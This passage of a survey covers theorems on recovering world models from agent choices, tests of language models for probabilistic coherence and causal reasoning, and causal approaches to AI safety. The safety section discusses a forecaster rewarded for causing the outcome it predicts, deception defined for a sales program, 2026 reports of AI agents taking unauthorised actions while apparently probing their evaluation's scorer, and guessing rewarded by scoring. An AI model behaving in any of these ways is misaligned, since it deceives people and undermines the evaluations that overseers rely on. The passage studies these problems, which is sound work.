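Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption for any useful δ, but the procedure still worked. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, its average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600.

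For agents trained on 500 steps, longer goals reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, probably because the agents' own beliefs about the environment were wrong. These agents were model-based, meaning that each estimated transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, but it does not test the more surprising claim that an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

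The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose a robot must open a door with its next action and can push or pull. It needs to know which is more likely to work, but pushing is the better choice whether pushing and pulling have chances of 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal one-step agent's choices put no limit on any single transition probability. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

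### Transition probabilities and causes

A recovered world model of this kind covers the effects of the agent's own actions, but it can leave open which variable causes which. Suppose that after a certain action, 25% of patients have both disease X and disease Y, 25% have only X, 12.5% have only Y, and the rest have neither. These transition probabilities could arise whether X causes Y within that step or Y causes X.

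An agent that pursues goals with its existing actions does not need to know whether X causes Y. It does need to know once someone introduces a vaccine against X, because Y then falls to 25% of patients if X causes Y and stays at 37.5% if it doesn't. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. They suggest that agents may form a hierarchy like Pearl's, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge.

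### Average performance and hidden states

Both theorems assume a worst-case bound. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that regret is low on average over a set of either-or goals, and it allows the agent to choose at random. The proof treats each goal as a bet between two options whose chances of success add up to 1. An agent that picks the wrong side of a 90/10 bet one time in ten loses about 9% of the best possible success rate. On a 51/49 bet, it loses less than 4% even if it always picks the wrong side. An agent with low regret can therefore make many mistakes on close bets but few on clear ones. The limit on clear bets is enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately, because most of the thresholds k in a long goal give clear bets.

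The weaker assumption gives a weaker result. One term in Nayebi's bound on the average error shrinks as goals get longer, but another, proportional to the average regret, does not. For one setting of a constant in his proof, an average regret of 3% adds 4.5 percentage points to the bound. The error for a single transition can also be large even when the average error is small.

Nayebi states that if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the causal knowledge the agent must have is knowledge of the effects of actions, which the recovered numbers describe. He proves that these numbers do not, in general, determine counterfactuals, such as where the agent would have ended up had it acted differently on a particular occasion. The hospital's trials did not determine counterfactuals either.

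Nayebi also addresses what an agent must learn when it cannot see the whole state, a question Richens and colleagues had left open. Different hidden states can then produce the same observations, so good performance no longer determines the transition probabilities. He proves that the agent's memory must distinguish between past experiences if they lead to clearly different predictions on the tests it faces. Other results show that when an agent's tasks come from a mixture of regimes, it must remember which regime it is in. In February 2026, Harwood, Faustino and Altair also published work on what can be inferred about the environment from optimal policies, which Nayebi groups with the results for fully observed settings.

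### How much the theorems assume

The 2024 theorem requires an agent to make good decisions after every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable. A yes-or-no variable allows four such interventions: leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or swap the two. Ten variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, not counting mixtures. Some interventions, such as giving every patient a disease, make no practical sense. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer interventions would still reveal part of the causal model, but their theorem does not specify which part.

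Neither of the first two papers identifies a deployed system that meets its condition, and the agents that Richens and colleagues trained for a world of 20 states did not meet theirs. It would also be hard to show that a system does, because a worst-case bound covers every goal or every change and an examiner can test only some of them. Nayebi's average is easier to estimate from a random sample, but it applies only to the set of goals being sampled.

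The 2025 assumption can be weakened, because the proof uses only the either-or goals with their different thresholds, not every goal up to the maximum depth. With 20 states, 5 actions and 100 attempts at each transition, there are still about 200,000 of these goals. An agent could be excellent at everything its users care about and do badly on them, since few users want a robot to bet on how often a door will open. The theorem would not apply to that agent, which might still have a world model.

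### Compared with Savage's theorem

Savage also derived a model from choices, but his theorem makes different assumptions and recovers something else:

| | Assumed about the agent | Known in advance | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage (1954) | ranks all acts consistently | neither its probabilities nor its values | its own probabilities and utilities |
| Changing conditions (2024) | low regret after every local intervention | its utility function | the true causal model |
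| Sequential goals (2025) | a fixed share of the best success rate on every goal | the goals | the true transition probabilities |
| Average performance (2026) | low average regret on a set of goals | the goals | the transition probabilities, on average |

An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms can make consistent choices and still have wrong beliefs. An observer would recover an 80% belief in rain from the choices of the forecaster who always gives it that chance, however often it rained. The newer theorems exclude such an agent by requiring good performance in the real environment, and they drop the axioms. As Richens and colleagues put it, the theorems assume competence, which people can measure, instead of rationality, which current systems do not satisfy.

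For the same reason, the newer theorems do not show that a capable agent is coherent. In the door example, with ten pushes and δ = 0.5, the robot could switch at 6 when betting on how often the door opens and at 2 when betting on how often it stays shut. Dividing by ten gives estimates of 0.6 for open and 0.2 for shut, which should add up to 1. With longer goals, both estimates approach the true probabilities and the incoherence disappears, but at any fixed depth the agent can meet the condition without obeying the rules of probability. Cox's conditions and this kind of competence therefore do not imply each other.

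### Extraction and representation

The titles of the first two papers claim that agents "learn" or "contain" world models. The theorems prove only that a policy, the complete rule for what the agent does in each situation, determines the model. Suppose a doctor knows nothing about X and Y but owns a book that lists the right decision for every mixture of changes. Her policy is optimal, so an observer could recover the causal model from her decisions as before. But we wouldn't say that she understands the diseases, though whoever wrote the book presumably did.

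Richens and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. The observer also does much of the calculation, since getting the 25% in the painkiller example requires solving two equations.

The size of the book is a reason to expect that a trained network does more than encode the transition probabilities. A world of 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 of them, while the either-or goals with 100 attempts need about 200,000 answers, and longer goals need more. A network with limited memory, trained on a sample of goals and tested on new ones, can hardly store every answer. Computing the answers from something like the 2,000 probabilities would take far less memory. This is a plausible argument about how training works, but none of the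 three papers proves it.

Direct evidence that a system uses a model has to come from inside the system. Richens and Everitt cite a language model trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity, and when they altered that representation, its predictions changed to match the altered board. This is better evidence that the network uses a model than its predictions alone. But the representation describes the state of the board, whereas the 2025 procedure recovers how an environment changes. Richens and colleagues also warn of circularity, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly when someone alters its internal model is already close to assuming that it has a causal model.

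Extraction can also miss a model that the agent has. If an agent knows its environment well but plans badly, its choices will give misleading estimates. If the agent instead acts nearly optimally according to its own mistaken model, the 2025 procedure recovers that model, including its errors. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether an estimate of 0.5 for the door comes from poor planning or a false belief.

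All the recovery methods depend on knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. If the observer of the doctor overestimates the cost of pain relief by 1, every benefit looks one point lower than it is. The doctor still switches at 0.75 after the cure for X, but the observer now concludes that 58% of patients have Y instead of 25%. This is a minor difficulty for a robot that reliably pursues the goals people give it, but when a system's aims are in doubt, an observer can trust the recovered model only as far as the assumption about those aims.

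## 2021 to 2026: tests of language models for coherence and causal reasoning

Language models are now the most widely used reasoning programs. They are neural networks that learn to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Their designers built in neither the rules of probability nor causal graphs, so researchers use both as tests. They check whether a language model's probabilities follow the rules of probability and whether its causal answers agree with a known causal model.

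A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Its probabilities over strings of text are therefore coherent by construction. But Cox's conditions concern propositions, and many strings can express the same proposition. The multiplication does not make the probability of "yes" after "Will it rain?" consistent with the probability of "yes" after "Will it stay dry?"

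### Examples in the prompt as evidence

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could read "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" and continue with "Polish". OpenAI had not trained it to learn from lists of examples. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that this ability, called in-context learning, comes from predicting ordinary documents. In their account, every document has a hidden concept, such as the pattern of a short biography, which goes from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts documents well has to infer the concept from the opening lines. It makes the same inference from a list of examples, and each example raises the probability of the concept they share.

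But such a list doesn't look like a document, since a biography does not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Suppose each example is three times as likely under the right concept as under a rival, but each jump is twice as likely under the rival. The odds then improve by a factor of 1.5 per example, reaching about 3,300 to 1 in favour of the right concept after 20 examples. If each jump were four times as likely under the rival, the odds after 20 examples would be about 300 to 1 against the right concept, and would worsen with more examples. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows if, for every rival, the information in an example outweighs the disturbance from the jump.

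The theorem assumes that the model reproduces the distribution of its training text exactly and that the concept in the prompt also occurs in that text. Xie and colleagues tested the theorem by training small networks on an artificial corpus with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the corpus had only one concept and when the prompts used concepts missing from the corpus. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although the order contained no information about the task.

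### Patients who do not exist

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the question in its title on models that people were using. In its example, a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients doesn't matter, so the forecast for patient 51 should equal the average forecast for patient 100 after the model has generated results for patients 51 to 99. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

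Suppose a rain forecaster starts by treating all rates of rain as equally likely. After three wet days out of four, she gives the next day a 2/3 chance of rain. If she imagines that day is wet, her forecast for the day after becomes 5/7, and if she imagines it is dry, 4/7. Weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, these forecasts average to 2/3, as they should, because imagining a day gives her no new evidence. If she instead went to 90% after an imagined wet day and 50% after an imagined dry one, her average would be 77%, and she would expect more rain without having observed anything new.

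Falck and colleagues gave six models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, results from biased coins and had them generate further flips. When the models had seen 50 flips and generated 25, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. When they generated 100, more of them left that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short text records of symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

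The long sequences are weak evidence for that conclusion. A model that goes wrong on 1% of steps has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100, which is why Falck and colleagues concentrated on short sequences. The property also holds only for a reasoner who treats the order as irrelevant, so a coherent reasoner who suspects that wet days come in spells can violate it. The failures therefore show that the models did not treat interchangeable data as interchangeable, which would still mislead the drug company. All six models are now several generations old. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) suggests that language models may be sensitive to order because they mark each token with its position, and these marks can affect the prediction. In the paper's simplified calculation, the largest possible effect shrinks roughly with the square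 root of the number of observations.

### Bayesian updating in controlled tasks

A network can learn to update almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on tasks whose correct answers they could calculate. In one task, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner. After the network has seen 16 pairs, four partners remain possible for the next symbol, and each should get a probability of 25%. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, far too many to memorise. The uncertainty in the transformer's predictions differed from the correct amount by 0.003 bits on average. For comparison, a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits of uncertainty. A network of similar size that cannot look back at selected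 parts of the sequence was off by 1.85 bits.

In another task, the network had to track a changing hidden state from noisy signals. Its error was below 0.0001 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the length it had trained on, and rose to 0.03 bits at 50 steps. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to tasks like these, which involve eliminating possibilities or tracking a state. They also prove that, with unlimited data and capacity, ordinary training leads to the Bayesian prediction, with a prior set by the training data. A network trained on coins with every bias equally common would learn the rain forecaster's formula, while the predictions of one trained mostly on fair coins would stay closer to 1/2.

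General language models learn their priors from text. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often started with a biased prior about a coin but broadly followed Bayes' rule when given flips. The flips also influenced the models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias in the prompt.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, got a less favourable result from seven openly available models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). After each of 100 flips, they asked the model to predict the next one and recorded the probability it gave to heads. The correct probability again comes from the rain forecaster's calculation, so after 75 heads in 100 flips it is 76/102, or about 75%. Small models stayed too close to 50%. Larger ones told the coins apart better, but often went too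 far towards 0 or 1. Asking for a prediction may have caused part of this overshoot. The best prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always "heads", so a model that gives that answer a probability near 1 may not be nearly certain that the coin will land heads.

Samanta and colleagues also asked models to infer which of four types of film viewer had given a series of ratings, and then to predict that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions did not reliably improve. The results were similar when models had to judge the urgency of medical cases in which patients exaggerated or played down their symptoms. Larger models inferred the patients' styles better, but still rated moderately urgent cases too close to the extremes.

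### Checking answers against one another

Tests of coherence don't need a known correct answer, because they compare several answers from the same model. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) compared models' judgments with identities that any probabilities must satisfy, and found systematic violations similar to those that psychologists find in people. When the models were asked repeatedly about the same event, their answers varied most for events of intermediate probability.

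Zhu and Griffiths relate this pattern to a theory that people judge probabilities by imagining a few cases and counting those in which the proposition is true. Suppose someone imagines five cases, counts r of them, and uses the rain forecaster's formula, (r + 1)/(5 + 2). If the proposition's true probability is 0.8, her estimates will average 5/7, or 0.71, for the proposition and 2/7 for its denial, which add up to 1. But if the proposition can come true in two mutually exclusive ways, each with probability 0.4, her estimates will average 3/7 for each way. Together these make 0.86, more than the 0.71 she gives the whole proposition.

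In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied such identities to forecasts, whose accuracy nobody can check until the events happen. They score an inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee with a Dutch book against the forecaster, using logarithmic scores instead of tickets. A model that gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win has a violation score of 0.041. A model that gives a proposition 75% and its denial 30% is less inconsistent, with a score of 0.003. Paleka and colleagues reported that forecasters with better consistency scores also tended to have lower squared penalties once the outcomes were known. Consistency is still only a substitute for accuracy, since the rain forecaster who always says 80% would get a perfect consistency score.

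The newest test asks for something harder than a proposition and its denial. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, examined whether a model's probability for an event agrees with the probabilities it gives when the same question is split into cases. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. A careful source is right 85% of the time and a careless one 55%, and the model has to judge from its past reports which kind a particular newspaper is. The correct probabilities are:

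- the newspaper is careful: 25.8%
- the plant will close, if the newspaper is careful: 11.4%
- the plant will close, if the newspaper is careless: 37.4%

The probability that the plant will close must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. Some items stated every probability, and others used words such as "usually". He measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

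| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Correlation of gap with error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1,100 |

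Asking some questions in three wordings gives an estimate of the persistent gap. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's changes direction with the wording, so averaging its answers across wordings would remove much of it. Gemini's gap persists across wordings. The estimates of the persistent gap rest on 57 items and have wide margins of error. Only those for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku are clearly above zero.

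In every model, the probabilities of the alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of 1, and gaps were tiny on artificial problems that stated all the numbers. The gaps were largest for claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A 2026 model will therefore probably pass a test that uses only propositions and their denials, but the result will reveal very little about its coherence.

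### What a coherence score predicts

Within every model in Potash's test, answers with larger gaps were further from the truth. The average error was two to five times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. This is partly automatic, because when two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. Difficulty probably also contributes, since the problems stated in words produced both larger gaps and larger errors. Whatever the cause, an examiner can use the gap to decide which answers to distrust, and the test is cheap. The 1,590 questions cost about $4 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $70 for Grok 4.7.

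A small gap gives much less assurance. Even with gaps below 0.1, the average error was 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of this error depends on how a model turns "usually" into a number, and there is no single right way to do that. But the finding fits the distinction between coherence and calibration, because a model that misjudges a source the same way in all its answers can be coherent but poorly calibrated.

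The examiner also can't use the gap to decide which answer to keep. When Gemini's direct and calculated answers differed by more than 0.5, the calculated answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases, but for Haiku it was closer in only 28%. Across all questions, no model's calculated answer was closer more than half the time. Replacing the direct answer with the calculated one would make every model coherent but, on the whole, no more accurate.

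Longer reasoning did not help either. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, the text a model generates to work out an answer. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wording that prompted more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers. Model size may matter more. Opus 5.5 was far more coherent than Haiku 5.5, a smaller and faster model from the same developer, but the two probably differ in more than size. Coherence has not simply risen with capability. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin flips, and Falck and colleagues suggested that its extra training to follow instructions might be responsible.

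### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, trained models on a flight recommendation task with five rounds. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, then learns which one the user prefers. The user's preferences stay the same throughout, so each choice is evidence about the next. A program can calculate the ideal Bayesian recommendation because each preference takes one of only five values.

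*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two fine-tuned copies of a language model, mainly Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. One copy had been trained on the user's true choices and the other on a Bayesian program's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong. On new conversations, the copy trained on the recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the true choices. The original model's agreement was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

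The Bayesian program's imperfect recommendations taught the models better than the correct answers did. In the first round, the assistant knows nothing about the user, so the user's true choice looks arbitrary and teaches the model nothing it can reuse. The Bayesian recommendation is the best guess from the evidence so far, so a model that imitates it has to learn how to use that evidence. Measuring agreement with the program favours the copies trained to imitate it, but Qiu and colleagues also found that these copies predicted the users' real choices better than those trained on the correct answers.

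The two copies also differed in their mistakes. When the Bayes-trained copy chose wrongly, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last. For the other copy, the figures were 48% and 26%. Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the network's internal activity, and these were closer to the correct ones in the Bayes-trained copy. Moving its estimates into the other copy improved that copy's recommendations, but not to the same level. So the training seems to have improved both the estimates and how the network uses them to make a choice.

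Qiu and colleagues reported that the gains carried over to recommending hotels and choosing products in an online shop. This transfer is useful, but both tasks still involve inferring one person's fixed preferences from a few choices, so it does not show that the same model would reason more coherently about a medical test or a question about π.

### From probabilities to decisions

A model may give a good probability and then act badly on it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate errors in probability from errors in decision by asking for each independently. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of disease, and the loss is 1 for failing to treat a sick patient and 3 for treating a healthy one. Treatment has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and withholding it has an expected loss of 0.6. A model that estimates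 the chance of disease at 80% should treat, given that estimate, which would add 0.6 to the expected loss. If it withholds treatment instead, the second error cancels the first, and a test of the decision alone would miss both.

Sun and colleagues give a model labelled records and ask it about a new case. When the records had at most one feature and the models could reason before answering, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors in their probabilities or decisions. With three and five features, they made errors, mostly in the probabilities. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made poor decisions even in the simple cases. When given the correct probability, it still chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time.

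Some of the errors in the probabilities may come from a different prior. Under the hidden rule, the outcome depended only on how many of the five features were present, and there were 50 records for each count. Two of the five features can be present in ten ways, so a model that looked for records with exactly the same two features would find about five. Such a model would be reasoning sensibly from another assumption about how the records arose. The errors fell when Sun and colleagues scored the answers on the assumption that the particular features matter.

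Sun and colleagues also trained models to report probabilities, to make decisions, or to do both. Training on probabilities improved the probabilities but not necessarily the decisions, and training on decisions improved only the decisions. Training on both improved both, but the gains depended on asking questions in the same format as in training. These results limit what a coherence test can certify, because a model could learn to make good choices without being able to report the probabilities that justify them.

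### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary test scores give models little reason to report uncertainty. They first show that training on text alone should produce some hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only learn it from text that mentions it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong unless it declines to answer.

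Most popular tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1 if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who train for high scores on these tests train their models to guess. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. The expected score from answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 for a model that is 80% sure, and −0.6 for one that is 60% sure.

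The arithmetic is sound and applies to any system that maximises its score. It does not show how much the new scoring would reduce hallucination, because a model also needs a usable estimate of its own chance of being right. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the model must also learn to act on that estimate.

### Recalled causes and inferred causes

Some causal questions test knowledge and others test inference, and the two are easy to confuse. Many texts state whether altitude affects temperature, but deciding whether a treatment works from a table of hospital records and a statement of who chose the treatment requires inference. The causal hierarchy theorem rules out learning the effects of interventions from observations alone, but a language model can still answer the first kind of question because the texts it learned from include statements about causes and reports of experiments.

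In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) tested a method based on GPT-4 on a standard set of paired variables, where the task is to say which one causes the other. The method was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier algorithm. But the earlier algorithms worked from measurements without knowing what the variables were, whereas the language model saw only the names. They also found signs that the models had memorised part of the data set.

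In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues argued that language models only learn which causal statements occur together in text and repeat them, without any model of the mechanism that makes them true. This account explains correct answers about altitude and predicts failure on unfamiliar variables, so a test with invented variables can count against it.

The CLadder benchmark (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests causal reasoning with about 10,000 yes-or-no questions on Pearl's levels of seeing, doing and imagining. Each question describes a causal graph and some probabilities, sometimes with invented words for variables or with relationships that contradict common sense. GPT-4 answered about 62% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Prompting it to identify the graph, the type of question and the right formula in turn raised this to about 70%. *Can Large Language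 Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 17 models could work out causal relations from stated correlations, and found that they did little better than chance. Further training helped, but the gains did not carry over to altered versions of the questions.

The newest models do much better on at least one part of this. Potash's test includes problems with a confounder, such as the production line that a battery came from. The staff of a fictional laboratory charged 300 batteries slowly or quickly, and recorded how many kept most of their capacity:

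| | Slow charging | Fast charging |
|---|---|---|
| Older line | 110 of 139 | 3 of 23 |
| Newer line | 22 of 57 | 36 of 81 |
| All | 132 of 196 (67.3%) | 39 of 104 (37.5%) |

The older line made 54% of the batteries. The adjustment formula gives 0.54 × 110/139 + 0.46 × 22/57, or 60.5%, if every battery is charged slowly, and 27.5% if every battery is charged fast. Seven models each answered ten questions of this kind, and in 68 of the 70 cases the answer almost exactly matched the adjustment calculated from the model's own figures. Both exceptions came from this table. DeepSeek V4-Pro gave 67.35% for slow charging and GLM 5.3 gave 37.5% for fast charging, which are the observed rates in the bottom row. Each had given all the figures for the adjustment correctly when Potash asked for them separately, but then gave the observed rate when asked about the effect of an intervention.

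Such problems depend little on recalled facts, so a model that only repeated familiar causal statements could not solve them. However, the evidence is narrow. It comes from five tables, and each problem states that the production line is the only common influence, which the records cannot establish. The models had to apply this assumption, but they did not have to judge whether it was true or say what would have happened to a particular battery under the other treatment.

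All of the problems also had answers, whereas the hospital problem has none when nobody has recorded severity. In that case, a good reasoner would reply that the data do not settle the question. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise, that reply scores zero, while a confident answer of 50% might score a point.

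## 2018 to 2026: what the foundations contribute to safe and aligned systems

A system's behavior depends on what its training rewards as well as on its beliefs, and a coherent reasoner can have almost any goal. Some safety researchers therefore use causal graphs to work out what behavior an objective encourages. Others want to build a reasoner with no goals, or to add checks that work whatever a system's goals are.

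### Incentives in a causal graph

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with added decision and utility nodes. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, and the arrows into it come from what the agent can see when it chooses. A utility node stands for what the agent maximises. Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues used these diagrams in "Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective" (2021) to ask which variables an agent benefits from influencing.

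Suppose a program forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. Its developers train it with the squared penalty from the accuracy argument, and the public reads its forecasts. The diagram has five arrows:

| Arrow | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Finances → forecast | The program sees the bank's accounts |
| Finances → run | A weak bank is more likely to suffer a run |
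| Forecast → run | Depositors read the forecast |
| Forecast → score | The penalty depends on the number published |
| Run → score | The penalty depends on what happens |

Suppose the chance of a bank run is 5% if the forecast is below 20% or nobody reads it, and 99% after a higher forecast, because depositors panic. The expected penalty is 0.0475 for a forecast of 5% and 0.0099 for a forecast of 99%, so the program scores best by publishing 99% and causing the run.

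To test for an instrumental control incentive, Everitt and colleagues keep the decision fixed and let one variable respond as if the agent had decided differently. If the forecast stays at 99% but depositors react as if it were 5%, the expected penalty rises to 0.93. The program therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the run, meaning that its score depends on its influence over the run. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility. Here the chain is forecast → run → score.

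The developers can stop a forecast from affecting its own score. In a scheme that Stuart Armstrong proposed for question-answering systems, they would withhold a random tenth of the forecasts and score only those. Nobody reads the scored forecasts, so they cannot cause a run, and the best forecast is now 5%. The published forecasts then estimate what would happen without publication. If the chance of a run without publication were 30%, the program would publish 30% and still set off the run, but its training would no longer reward it for causing one.

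The diagram does not show whether the program would score better by alarming depositors or by calming them. If panic made a run only 90% likely, the higher forecast would have an expected penalty of 0.09, and the program would score best by keeping depositors calm. The analysis also depends on the designers' knowledge, because a designer who forgets that depositors read forecasts will draw a diagram with no incentive in it. Finally, the diagram describes the objective used in training, and a trained network may pursue a different one.

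### Deception and harm as causal claims

Causal models can also give exact meanings to words that appear in safety rules. In "Honesty Is the Best Policy" (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. They infer belief and intention from behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and it intends an outcome if bringing about that outcome is a reason for its choice.

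For example, suppose a sales program tells a buyer that a car's brakes are sound when they are not. If a faulty sensor misled the program, it would also let its own delivery robot drive the car, so it is mistaken and not deceiving anyone. But if it keeps the robot out of the car, and would not have mentioned the brakes to a buyer who already trusted them, then it spoke in order to make the buyer believe something false, which is deception. An examiner can check both conditions by running the program in altered situations, which is harder to do with a human salesman. A similar question is whether the unauthorised actions by AI agents disclosed in 2026 were errors of belief or of aim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated one incident in August 2026 and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked, which points to aim.

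Harm is harder to define. In 2022 Richens and colleagues defined it counterfactually, as how much worse off someone is than they would have been under a default action. Applying this definition to severe hospital patients gives different results under the two models of recovery, which no trial can tell apart. In the original model the treatment harms nobody, so a system that subtracts one extra point for each person it harms values the treatment at 0.1, the gain in the recovery rate, and should treat these patients. In the altered model the treatment harms 30% of them, so its value is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 and the system should not treat them. A developer who writes this definition into a system must also supply an assumption about how each patient's outcomes with and without treatment are related.

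### A bound on harm

Yoshua Bengio has led the most direct attempt to base AI safety on Bayesian reasoning. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that blocks any action an AI system proposes if the risk is too high. The true risk is unknown because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. If several theories fit the evidence and one of them is correct, the average of their risk estimates may be too low, but the highest estimate cannot be lower than the correct one.

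Some committee members deserve less attention than others, so the guardrail has to decide which theories to consult. Suppose an agent at a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and four theories started with equal probability:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm | Share of running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 100% |
| B | 25% | 1% | 29% |
| C | 10% | 2% | 11% |
| D | 5% | 40% | 5% |

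The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 2.5%. A guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 5% would let the agent open the valve if it used this average. Bengio and colleagues' rule lists the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and those before it. The risk estimate is the highest chance of harm among the theories kept. With α at 4%, the rule keeps all four theories, so the estimate is 40% and the guardrail blocks the action. With α at 8%, the rule drops theory D, so the estimate is 2% and the guardrail allows the action.

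They proved that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm stays at or below this figure at all times and for every action. With a prior of 25% for each theory, the guarantee holds with probability at least 84% when α is 4%, and at least 96% when α is 1%.

The proof tracks 1 divided by the true theory's probability, which starts at 4 in the example. New data can push this number up or down, but its expected value never rises as long as the true theory is producing the data. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 4% chance of ever reaching 25 times its starting value, which here is 100. The true theory's probability therefore has at most a 4% chance of ever falling below 1%, and as long as it stays above 1%, a guardrail with α at 1% keeps the theory on the list.

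The guarantee requires more caution as the number of theories grows. If a million start out equally likely, 95% assurance requires an α below 0.00000005, so a theory with a current probability of one in ten million can block an action. When the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove a stronger result. After enough data, though the theorem does not specify how much, the guardrail can rely on just the theory with the largest product of probability and chance of harm, which is theory D in the table.

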